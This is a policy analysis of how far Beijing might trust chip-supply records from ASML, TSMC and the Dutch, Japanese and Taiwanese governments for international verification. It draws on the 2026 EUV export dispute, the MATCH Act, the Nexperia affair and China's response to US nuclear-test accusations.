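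The American side produced much less evidence. Senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they believed ASML was not acting in good faith and that it had exported EUV-related equipment to China. They refused to supply documents because the information was sensitive, and they did not claim to have proof that a machine was operating there. The Commerce Department did not answer repeated questions about proof. Gore-Langton adds that the US had aired similar suspicions before, also without evidence, and that nobody knew why they had resurfaced.

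ASML denied the equipment charge too. In *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Shah, Dey and Peverieri quote its statement that it had sent China neither an EUV machine nor any parts or equipment "specially designed" for one. They also quote the Dutch foreign ministry's reply that equipment on the control lists needs a licence and that the ministry enforces this very strictly. In the quoted passages, the ministry neither vouched for ASML's count nor supported the Americans.

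The two sides were partly arguing about different things. ASML's count settles whether one of its complete machines is in China, but not whether parts or transport equipment got there, and the two sides could disagree about whether "specially designed" covers general-purpose parts. American agencies might also have mistaken intelligence about China's own EUV work for evidence of a smuggled machine, without ASML having done anything wrong. Shah and colleagues cite a Reuters report of December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine with a team of former ASML engineers.

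ASML deserves less credit for contradicting Washington than a disinterested party would, because it would have denied the charge whether or not it was true. An EUV machine in China could mean that ASML had broken Dutch and American export law or had lost control of its most sensitive product. The machine's presence there would also have helped the supporters of a bill in Congress that threatened a large part of ASML's Chinese business.

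The count is better evidence than the denial because other people can check it. Each of the 314 working machines is in a chipmaker's plant, so an inspector could ask the chipmakers or visit. The inspector would do best to start with the 26 retired machines, because a machine that has been switched off and taken apart sends no signals and the automatic alerts would be little help. The inspector would want to see where each one went and who took the parts.

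Chinese officials may already know whether ASML's count of its EUV machines was right. If they are sure that none of the machines is in China, they know that ASML was right on the point that mattered and that the American suspicion was wrong. No other government can confirm this. It would still be a narrow test of ASML's honesty, because the truth suited the company and Beijing has not yet seen how ASML handles a fact that would hurt it.

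The same episode also gives China reason for concern. When Washington asked where the machines were, ASML defended itself by counting its whole fleet and giving the count to American officials. The data favoured China in this case, but the US government now has a summary of the kind of record that an inspectorate would want to receive first.

### The MATCH Act and the Dutch campaign against it

The bill pending during that dispute was the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. Its sponsors want to stop China from buying chipmaking tools that it cannot build itself. They complain that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell and service equipment that American companies may not.

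*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) sets out the original plan. The Commerce Department would identify "chokepoint" tools, such as immersion DUV machines, and the bill would ban selling or servicing them anywhere in China, except at plants under American or allied control. The bill would also apply wider restrictions to all the plants of five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies through the foreign direct product rule.

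The details have changed since then. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), prepared for a committee vote in April, would allow 240 days from enactment, with one possible 60-day extension, and would expire after five years. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), by December negotiators had gone back to 150 days but softened the servicing rule, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban.

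A licence rule is clearly better for ASML's business than a ban, but it may be worse for ASML's independence as a source. Under a ban, the service records of the affected machines would stop. Under a licence rule, ASML would presumably have to tell the US government which machine needed work, where it was and who owned it before sending an engineer. Washington would then have its own copy of this service information, and any later American accusation might be based on it.

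Two provisions of the House substitute would add to the problem. One would require American agencies to list important Chinese chip plants and, while doing so, to give companies a way to share information confidentially. Under the other, if an ally failed to adopt matching controls, the Commerce Department would write directly to the heads of that country's toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties. Direct contact between Washington and toolmakers, which Dutch officials encouraged in a 2023 telephone call when they sent the Americans to ASML, would become something like standard procedure.

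The Dutch government has fought the US bill to curb ASML's sales hard. In June, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reported the second visit to Washington by Dutch cabinet members in a short time. In mid-November the foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

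By then the bill's supporters wanted to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, and Sjoerdsma told parliament that his main priority was to undo that link. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that he sought support from other European governments, and that ten Dutch MPs proposed a motion calling on the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's reach across borders. A few days later, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree such restrictions through consultation.

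As of 8 December 2026 the bill was not law, and its prospects were uncertain. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill, and Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the supporters needed. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, then said the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. The bill would probably survive a delay, because its Senate sponsors include both Democrats and Republicans, and Gallego expects enough support for further limits on exports of chip technology to China.

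The campaign is good evidence that the Dutch government will oppose Washington openly and for months when ASML's income is at stake. ASML expects about a fifth of its sales this year to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent in expectation of the bill.

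The quarrel over the bill is weaker evidence about how the Dutch would handle intelligence. Sjoerdsma objects to American officials deciding Dutch export policy. He has not publicly disputed what they believe about Chinese chip plants, and he could hold his position on the bill while accepting every American assessment of SMIC. The quarrel still has some value under the theory of biased advisers, because Dutch interests plainly differ from Washington's on sales and servicing.

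The Dutch also adopted much of what Washington wanted after earlier disputes, over EUV machines in 2019 and the older DUV models in 2024, and the cabinet is already preparing for the MATCH Act to pass. If the Dutch treated an American demand for ASML's records the same way, they would probably protest and delay, then negotiate an arrangement.

### Japan and Taiwan

Japan has as much reason as the Netherlands to dislike the bill. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon beside ASML as the bill's primary targets, and IO+ adds Tokyo Electron. Yet in these accounts the governments that object are European, and Japan appears only as a country the bill would affect. Japanese officials may be lobbying in private, which would fit how they wrote rules against China in 2023 without naming it, or they may mind the bill less. Beijing would find it hard to tell which is true, so Japan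 gets little of the credit that the Dutch earn by arguing in public.

Japan's security ties with the United States are also much closer. The US is bound by treaty to defend Japan and keeps more than 50,000 troops there. Since November 2022, American and Japanese personnel have jointly analyzed data from surveillance aircraft and other sources in the Bilateral Information Analysis Cell at Yokota Air Base, near Tokyo. When a Japanese official reports on activity in China, Americans may therefore have helped produce the assessment, though they would have no part in writing a photoresist maker's delivery notes.

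In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authorities added 601 entities from several countries, including Huawei and SMIC, to a list of buyers to which Taiwanese companies may not export strategic goods without a licence. The United States had already put Huawei on its own equivalent list in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. But Taiwan also had its own motives, and would hardly have needed American prompting to list Huawei. Chinese chipmakers have long recruited Taiwanese engineers, and China claims the island and refuses to rule out taking it by force.

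The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier but has no treaty obligation to defend it. Taiwanese leaders therefore have to worry more about keeping American goodwill than Dutch or even Japanese leaders do. They seem very unlikely to publish evidence of a secret American chip plant, or of American companies buying more AI processors than they had declared.

TSMC's own behaviour is more mixed. In September 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chip companies around the world for details of their stocks, orders and customers. TSMC answered, but said it had disclosed no data about individual customers. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC said it had contacted the Commerce Department on its own initiative. American law gave it strong reasons to do so, since the chip might have breached US export rules. Even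 so, TSMC reported a problem with a Chinese buyer to Washington, and an inspectorate would have to compete with Washington for such reports.

### What public conduct cannot show

The examples above are all public, but allied intelligence services try hard to keep their work secret. Chinese officials probably know one Dutch case well. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped the United States and Israel get the Stuxnet computer virus into Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The sabotage took place in about 2007, while international inspectors were visiting the plant. For twelve years, outsiders could not have learned of the Dutch role by watching Dutch diplomacy.

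Relations with Washington can also cool in private. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with American agencies. Such public statements are rare, and Beijing cannot verify this one.

A government can therefore quarrel with Washington over trade in public while cooperating closely with it in secret. Sjoerdsma could be opposing the MATCH Act in Congress in the same week that a Dutch agency gave the CIA a file on SMIC, and he might not know about it.

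Washington may also hold an ally's data without the ally's consent. In 2015 WikiLeaks published documents indicating that the US National Security Agency had listened in on Japanese ministries and companies. Even if a Japanese supplier could truthfully say that it had never shared its records with the Americans, an American accusation could still be based on those records.

China could make the opposite mistake of assuming that allies share everything. In the 2026 EUV dispute, Lutnick spent several meetings asking ASML where its machines were, which is hard to explain if Dutch and American agencies had been pooling all they knew about them.

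### Ranking the four

The table ranks the four sources on each of the theory's four kinds of dependence, with 1 as the most dependent on Washington. The ranks are judgements based on the record above, and some are close.

| Source | Repeats American data | Shares American interests | Yields to American pressure | Might withhold evidence against Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, including TSMC | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
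| Japan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Dutch government | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| ASML | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Japan is the most likely to repeat American data because it does joint analysis with the United States at Yokota, though Taiwan may well be just as likely. ASML is the least likely because it knows about its machines from selling and servicing them. The four are easier to rank by how closely their interests match Washington's. Taiwan comes first because it fears invasion, followed by Japan, which regards China as a military threat, then the Netherlands, which worries mainly about technology and trade, and finally ASML, which wants to keep its customers.

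ASML is more vulnerable to American pressure than the Dutch government is. The company depends on American parts and reportedly cancelled shipments that Dutch law still allowed, while Dutch ministers have shown that they can refuse Washington for a while. Japan could be more exposed to this pressure than its rank suggests, because Tokyo and Washington agree so often that outsiders rarely see what happens when they disagree.

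The last column is the least certain, because none of the four has had to decide in public whether to expose an American violation. Taiwan has the most to lose by exposing one. ASML would not want to embarrass the American chipmakers it sells to, but it would be about as reluctant to embarrass a Chinese customer, so its silence would reflect commercial interest more than loyalty to Washington. The Dutch government ranks last mostly because it has recently been willing to annoy Washington, which is weak evidence.

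On an undeclared plant in China, Beijing has the most reason to trust ASML's older sales and service records, and the least reason to trust a new assessment from Tokyo or Taipei. An American violation is a harder case, because TSMC knows the most about American purchases of AI chips, and Taiwan is the source most likely to keep quiet. The MATCH Act would weaken even ASML's credibility, since its licence rule for servicing would mean that American officials saw each new entry in ASML's Chinese service files first.

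## What China has said and done about the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and ASML

Chinese officials might rank the four differently. They do not seem to have said publicly whether they would believe Dutch export records or TSMC's wafer counts. But they have said a great deal about the suppliers' governments in disputes over export controls, and have sometimes retaliated.

The motives Beijing attributes to these governments matter most. If it thinks the Dutch restrict sales to China only because Washington forces them to, it has some reason to trust Dutch records that Washington never handled. If it thinks the Dutch want to hold China back anyway, removing American pressure would not make Dutch data more believable.

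### Coerced ally or willing partner

China first responded to the Dutch controls in March 2023, when it complained to the Dutch government. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said China was dissatisfied that the government had interfered in normal trade between companies. In January 2024, after the Dutch had partly withdrawn ASML's licence, the foreign ministry mostly blamed the United States. It accused the United States of coercing other countries into a technology blockade and called this bullying, but only urged the Dutch to be objective and honour contracts. The commerce ministry responded similarly in September 2024, when the Dutch extended their licence requirement to older immersion machines.

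If Chinese officials sincerely believe that Washington coerces the Dutch, they should readily accept Dutch records exposing an undeclared American plant, since Washington would not have pushed for their release. They could dismiss records about a Chinese plant as the product of American pressure. The belief would serve Beijing's interests in both cases, which is a reason to doubt that the officials hold it as firmly as they say.

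The Netherlands would be harder for Beijing to deal with if it were working with the United States willingly. The Dutch would then have their own motive for accusing China, so promises that American law had not influenced the file would not address the problem. Beijing would do better to ask for the original sales record and compare it with the Chinese buyer's copy.

### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia is a good test of the coercion story because there was documentary evidence of American involvement. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips, many of them for cars, and belongs to Shanghai-listed Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law that let him block or reverse the company's decisions. He cited serious governance failures and a risk that vital know-how would leave Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese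 chief executive and put an administrator in control of Wingtech's shares. By then the Chinese commerce ministry had stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in China, and European carmakers soon warned of shortages.

In October the court released papers showing that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's chief executive would almost certainly have to leave for the company to get an exemption from US export restrictions. Karremans denied acting at Washington's request. But an American demand followed by a Dutch intervention looks a lot like coercion, and Beijing could have made that its main complaint.

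Instead, the commerce ministry's statements that autumn mostly blamed the Dutch government. The ministry had a practical reason, since only the Dutch could withdraw the minister's order. Karremans suspended the order in November 2025, after China had begun to allow chip exports again, but the court's measures stayed in force.

Chinese officials had become milder by the following summer. Chen's *MOFCOM urges the Netherlands to stabilize semiconductor supply chains* (2026) reports that commerce minister Wang Wentao asked his Dutch visitor, Sjoerdsma, for a fair and predictable environment for Chinese investors. The commerce ministry said at its 16 July press conference that the two governments had agreed to encourage companies to settle their disputes through consultation (MOFCOM, 2026). Wingtech and Nexperia have not settled theirs. Wingtech said in November that the Dutch court's latest interim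 order lacked a factual basis and that it would appeal, according to Global Times' *China expects Dutch FM's visit to boost mutual trust, cooperation* (2026). Breaches of the court's measures could cost up to 300 million euros in total.

Wingtech rejects the order but is still using the Dutch appeal procedure. This is weak evidence that a Chinese company will take part in a foreign process that lets it respond, at least when its assets are at stake.

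The export stop matters more for supplier data. A Dutch minister deciding whether to release a file about a Chinese plant would remember the export stop of autumn 2025 and might withhold the file. Beijing can therefore cause the same selective withholding that it would fear from American pressure. But if the Dutch released the file anyway, the risk of retaliation would make it more believable, because they would have had good reason to check it carefully first. Other countries, such as Brazil and Indonesia, could draw that conclusion even if Beijing refused to.

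### The MATCH Act and a visit to Beijing

Chinese state media have covered the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act closely. Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) reports, without Chinese commentary, Sjoerdsma's promise to keep resisting even if Congress passes the bill. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) accuses Washington of overriding its allies' sovereignty and "pressuring them to help contain China". It also cites the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, who called the bill "extremely unwise".

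*Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, on the bill. Zhou objected to Washington "demanding that other countries, even its own allies, provide information" and rewrite their rules. Zhou was complaining about American power over the allies, and did not suggest that the information they provided would be false. Sending Dutch files directly to an inspectorate, without Washington seeing them first, would partly address that complaint.

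Other Chinese experts have described the Dutch as having more of a choice. Cui Hongjian, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, told Global Times that Dutch restrictions on technology exports were "driven by alignment with US policies", and that the Netherlands should show more autonomy. His wording leaves open the possibility that the Dutch aligned voluntarily. Two days later, *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (Zhang, 2026) reported Cui's view that security considerations had shaped the Dutch approach to chips.

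The foreign minister in that headline, Tom Berendsen, was in China from 23 to 25 November 2026. He said in Beijing that the Netherlands was working to stop the American bill and would always make its own decisions on export controls. Beijing presumably welcomed this, but if the Dutch always decide for themselves, they also chose to restrict ASML's sales in 2023 and 2024. Beijing therefore cannot consistently praise Dutch independence now while blaming every earlier Dutch control on American coercion.

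The visit produced a joint text, the *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The two governments reaffirmed the importance of their regular consultations on export controls, the ninth round of which took place in Shenzhen on 5 November. They also agreed to hold consultations on arms control and welcomed further exchange on AI development and safety. The declaration does not mention verification or the sharing of supplier records, but it gives Dutch and Chinese officials a forum where they could discuss, for example, a suspicious delivery address without American officials present.

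### Dutch reports about Chinese conduct

The Chinese embassy in The Hague has responded to Dutch security reports at least three times in 2026. Those responses are a more direct guide than trade complaints to how Beijing would receive a Dutch accusation.

On 18 June the Chinese embassy in the Netherlands objected to passages about China in the new Dutch security strategy, which it said "seriously contradict objective facts", according to Global Times' *Chinese embassy in Netherlands expresses strong dissatisfaction over false allegations* (2026). In the autumn the two Dutch intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, warned that they expected more Chinese cyberattacks, as Nieuws.nl's *China protesteert tegen Nederlandse waarschuwingen over hack* (2026) reported. The embassy replied on 7 October that the warning was full of untruths and groundless accusations, according to 中国侨网's *中使馆驳斥荷兰安全部门有关报告涉华内容*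 (2026). A month later it rejected a report by the Dutch cybersecurity authorities in similar terms and told them to "abandon ideological bias", according to Global Times' *China expresses strong opposition to Dutch report alleging Chinese cyberattacks* (2026).

As reported, the October and November statements do not mention the United States. Chinese officials tend to describe the Dutch as victims of American coercion when they restrict exports, but the embassy blames the Dutch themselves when they accuse China of hacking. It could easily have called the reports recycled American intelligence, since the Netherlands is a close US ally.

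The omission may mean little, since an embassy's job is to put pressure on its host government. If it means anything, it suggests that Beijing sees the Dutch as biased for their own reasons. A source with its own bias can still be independent of Washington, so Beijing could reject Dutch reports about Chinese plants and believe Dutch reports about American ones without contradicting itself.

The embassy also did not dispute any particular incident or technical detail, which would have been hard because the October warning was largely a forecast. A delivery address is more specific, and a flat denial would look weak if inspectors could visit it.

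### Japan

In 2023 Chinese officials still spoke to Japan as a fellow victim of the United States. That April, foreign minister Qin Gang reminded his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once bullied Japan's chip industry, and warned Japan not to help it do the same to China. When Japan issued its export rules for chipmaking equipment in May, China's commerce ministry called them an abuse of export controls but did not immediately retaliate against the equipment makers.

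China's relations with Japan became far worse in November 2025, when the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japan could use its armed forces if China attacked Taiwan. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of dual-use goods (civilian goods with possible military uses) where they might strengthen the Japanese military. It also threatened to penalize anyone in another country who passed such Chinese goods on to Japan, claiming a power over foreign companies much like the one it condemns in American export law.

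Kapoor (2026), in *China targets Japanese companies over 'remilitarization'*, reports that on 24 February China's commerce ministry named 20 Japanese entities and barred Chinese exporters from selling them dual-use goods. The 20 include parts of the Mitsubishi group and Japan's space agency. The ministry put another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list for stricter checks. It said it wanted to curb Japan's "remilitarisation" and nuclear ambitions, and that companies acting in good faith had nothing to fear. None of the companies Kapoor names is a chip toolmaker.

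These measures fit the willing-partner reading much better than the coercion one. Beijing accuses Japan of pursuing military aims of its own, which would not depend on American pressure. Chinese officials could therefore see a Japanese government assessment of a Chinese chip plant as motivated by hostility, even if they were sure no American had helped write it. A photoresist maker might also worry that Beijing would put it on the next list if it handed over its delivery notes.

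Even so, Chinese officials accept some Japanese information. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on June 22, 2026* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a reporter asked about Japanese press reports on records of a 1940 military medical conference. The records suggested that Japanese army doctors had repeatedly transfused animal blood into people, probably in China. Guo did not question the Japanese records. He cited evidence from a 1949 Soviet trial of Japanese officers and said that discoveries like these had opened many people's eyes.

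The documents were old, matched evidence from elsewhere and embarrassed Japan, so nobody had an obvious motive to forge them. Beijing also welcomed what they showed. Japanese delivery notes that exposed an undeclared American plant would have some of the same advantages, but notes that exposed a Chinese plant would not embarrass Japan.

### Taiwan

Beijing would object to data from Taiwan whether or not it was accurate. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and does not accept that the authorities in Taipei can join a treaty or submit evidence as a government. If Chinese diplomats let an inspectorate register a file from Taiwan's trade ministry as a report from a state, they would be giving ground on Taiwan's status, which matters far more to them than one chip plant. They would therefore have a reason to refuse the file even if it proved that the United States was cheating.

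Chinese officials raise Taiwan even in meetings about other subjects. During Berendsen's visit, foreign minister Wang Yi called Taiwan one of China's core interests and said he hoped the Dutch would honour the one-China principle "through concrete actions", according to Xinhua's *China ready to deepen practical cooperation with Netherlands* (2026). The one-China principle is Beijing's position that Taiwan belongs to China and that the government in Beijing is China's only legal government. In the joint declaration, the Netherlands reaffirmed "its One China Policy", a phrase that lets each country define its own position.

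In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei". China responded by downgrading diplomatic relations and obstructing Lithuanian exports. Xinhua's *China hopes Lithuania will take early, decisive action to correct its mistakes* (2026) reported that, almost five years later, Guo was still calling on Lithuania to correct its mistakes before relations could return to normal. An inspectorate's staff would have to be very careful about how they labelled a Taiwanese file.

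Beijing can, however, accept an international body that collects facts in Taiwan, provided the arrangement avoids treating Taiwan as a state. The IAEA stopped recognising the government in Taipei in 1971 but kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under older agreements. It describes its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental and calls the place "Taiwan, China". Taiwan also belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and China is a member too. But the IAEA's inspectors there check Taiwan's own plants, and Beijing would probably find it harder to accept Taiwanese evidence about a plant on the mainland.

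TSMC could instead report as a private company. An inspectorate could also ask Nvidia and other customers for their purchase records, although many of those customers are American. Chinese officials can get records for TSMC's Nanjing plant themselves.

Getting the data from TSMC itself would avoid the argument about Taiwan's statehood but not the suspicion of American influence. In February 2025 the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's policy towards the island, accused Taiwan's ruling party of selling out the island's interests and said people there feared that TSMC would become an American company. Chinese officials might privately believe TSMC's figures but still refuse to let an inspectorate cite them.

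### ASML

Chinese commentators are usually gentler with ASML than with the Dutch government. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) describes the company as being in a "strategic dilemma" under American pressure. State media also often repeat ASML executives' warning that more restrictions would speed up China's development of rival machines. Beijing has apparently not taken measures against ASML like those it took against Japanese companies. It has good reason for restraint, because a break with ASML could leave Chinese chipmakers unable to maintain equipment they already own.

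Beijing has been less patient with TechInsights, a Canadian firm that sells information. In October 2025, a year after TechInsights found the TSMC-made chip in a Huawei processor, China's commerce ministry put the firm on its list of unreliable entities and barred organisations in China from sending it data. China needs ASML more than it needs TechInsights, so it might well treat ASML differently. But ASML's managers would have to consider the precedent before giving an inspectorate evidence against a Chinese customer.

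When Washington claimed that an EUV machine might be in China, Beijing could easily have cited a supplier's data against the United States. Chinese officials do not seem to have made much of this chance. The Chinese foreign ministry's transcript of Guo's briefing on 22 June, three days after the story broke, does not mention ASML. No reporter in the transcript asks about it, so Guo was not visibly avoiding the subject, and another official may have commented elsewhere. Beijing also had reasons to keep quiet, since endorsing ASML's count would have meant praising how well the company enforces a ban that China opposes, and might have drawn attention to China's own work on EUV.

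Unofficial commentators were less reserved. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reported from Beijing that some industry observers had ridiculed the American claim. The day after the story broke, *一台顶级光刻机流入中国* (2026), a post by the technology account ic芯网, argued that the Americans had offered no serial number or shipping trail, whereas ASML could trace every EUV machine after it left the factory. It concluded that Washington's real aim was to put more pressure on the Dutch. The account is a minor source and no guide to official thinking, but it preferred a supplier's records to an American assertion, as an inspectorate would hope.

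The news site Guancha covered the same story under a far less friendly headline. *涉华问题，阿斯麦急着向美国递投名状* (陈, 2026) accuses ASML of hurrying to give Washington a *toumingzhuang*, the proof of loyalty that an outlaw offers when joining a gang. The article repeats ASML's denial without challenging it, but objects to how eager ASML was to satisfy the Americans. A Chinese reader could believe every number in ASML's files and still resent the company for showing them to Washington first.

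Chinese law could turn that resentment into a practical obstacle. On 7 April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules that allow countermeasures when a foreign state applies its laws to Chinese interests in ways China considers unlawful, according to People's Daily Online. A 2021 data law also forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If the MATCH Act required ASML to send Washington service records from a Chinese plant, China might therefore punish the company for complying. China could exempt an inspectorate it had agreed to, but the agreement would need to include an explicit exemption.

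### What the statements were for

Most of these statements were moves in a negotiation. Chinese media praised Dutch independence while a Dutch minister was in Beijing and Congress was considering a bill that China wanted to stop. Chinese officials had a reason to say that Washington was coercing the Dutch whether or not they believed it, because saying so might encourage the Dutch to resist.

The expert comments also repeat the views of the same people. Global Times quoted Jian Junbo of Fudan University in three articles within five days, and Cui in two of them. Because the same newspaper chose these experts each time, the articles are not separate evidence of what Beijing thinks.

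Chinese media also write to appeal to readers at home. In July 2026, a report by American technology media about a Chinese breakthrough in lithography sent chip shares down around the world. Global Times' *A single report 'brings down' ASML's stock* (2026) accepted the American report, which was flattering to China, and presented it as a sign that the "US-led 'decoupling' strategy" was failing.

Almost all of China's statements about export controls are about whether a restriction is fair, and hardly any are about whether Dutch or Japanese records are true. A government can strongly object to a sales ban and still trust the seller's records. Chinese chipmakers still let ASML's engineers into their plants and rely on the company to keep their machines running, so they evidently trust its technical records enough to run a factory on them. But no Chinese official has yet had to accept one of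 those records as evidence against China.

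## How China has answered earlier accusations based on US and allied information

China has not yet faced an accusation based on ASML's files, but it has faced many based on other US and allied evidence. In some cases an international body also examined that evidence, as an inspectorate would. In each case, it matters who supplied the information, who analysed it, whether China took part, whom the result favoured and what China did next.

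### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. He was speaking at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but it cannot take effect until nine more states ratify it, including China and the United States, which have both signed it.

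DiNanno alleged that China had hidden the test by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that decoupling in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. The State Department put the apparent size of the 2020 event at 10 tonnes of TNT, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German foreign-policy institute SWP. By those factors, a decoupled explosion would actually have been 200 to 400 tonnes.

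President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A secret Chinese test would help to justify that, so Washington had an interest in making the accusation.

Unusually, an international organisation had its own data. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), based in Vienna, already runs a worldwide network of seismic and other stations, although the treaty is not in force. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said in a CTBTO statement (2026) that the network had picked up nothing that looked like a nuclear test at the time in question, and that later analysis had not changed this. He added that the network can detect test explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

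China's foreign ministry called the American charge "outright lies" on 9 February, according to AFP's *'Outright lies': China denies US allegations of secret nuclear tests* (2026). Two days later, Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, cited Floyd's CTBTO statement in an interview and concluded that it "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless, according to the ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). The ministry's account of the interview leaves out the 500-tonne threshold.

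Floyd's statement could not support that conclusion. Even on the generous assumption that the network would recognise one in twenty explosions with an apparent size of 10 tonnes, it would find nothing 95 percent of the time if China had carried out such a test, and nearly always if China had not. Finding nothing should therefore lower a 10 percent suspicion that China had tested to only about 9.5 percent.

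### The statement of 17 February

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, made more of the American case public at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw said he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence.

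The same day, Floyd answered further press enquiries in a second statement from the CTBTO (2026). He said the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC on 22 June 2020. Both were far below the level at which the network can identify a nuclear test, so nobody could assess their cause with confidence "with this data alone". The treaty provides other ways to investigate small explosions, but only once it is in force. Osugi (2026) explains in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that these include consultations and on-site inspections.

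Osugi, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, found it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned the two events in his first statement, on 6 February, and thought American officials might have contacted the CTBTO between the two statements. A more innocent explanation is that Yeaw had just named an exact minute, which Floyd's new statement covers. Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, because an event too small to identify is not an event "consistent with" a test, but anyone who had read only the first would have been surprised by the second.

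Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, published its own analysis. It found that the signal had some features of an explosion, but that a natural earthquake could produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station had recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Norway belongs to NATO, so experts in an allied country had declined to endorse an American accusation.

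SWP interprets the same signal more confidently, arguing that the 12-second gap fits an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity. Floyd's coordinates are a problem for this theory because they put the two events nearly 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi notes that they are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. But locations for such weak signals may be badly wrong, so they can't rule the theory out. SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive.

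### How China handled the second statement

After 17 February the CTBTO's findings no longer helped China much, but they did not prove the accusations either. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, repeated in Geneva on 23 February that the accusations were "completely groundless", according to Fakti's *Beijing* (2026), which cited Chinese state television.

The clearest evidence comes from a Chinese foreign ministry briefing two days later. A reporter from China Daily, a state newspaper, accurately described Floyd's new statement, including the two events and the uncertainty about their cause, and asked China to comment. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026) records Mao's reply that "the U.S. accusation is unsubstantiated and entirely groundless". She restated China's support for the treaty and accused Washington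 of looking for an excuse to test. She did not mention the two events or the CTBTO.

So China cited the organisation when its findings seemed to clear China, and ignored it when they became inconclusive. But Mao didn't attack the organisation, though she could have cited the timing of its second statement as a sign of American pressure. By August, according to SWP, the United States had not yet paid its 2026 contribution to the CTBTO. Mao may have held back because China values the organisation, or because discrediting Floyd would also have discredited the statement that Li had relied on. The ministry also left the finding in its published transcript, where it appears in the reporter's question.

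China had reasons to stay on good terms with Floyd. On his first trip there as head of the CTBTO, he had visited China's national data centre and several monitoring stations, according to the organisation. Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025) reports that he praised China in October 2025 for signing the treaty on the first day, and that the foreign ministry reaffirmed its commitment to disarmament when asked about his remarks.

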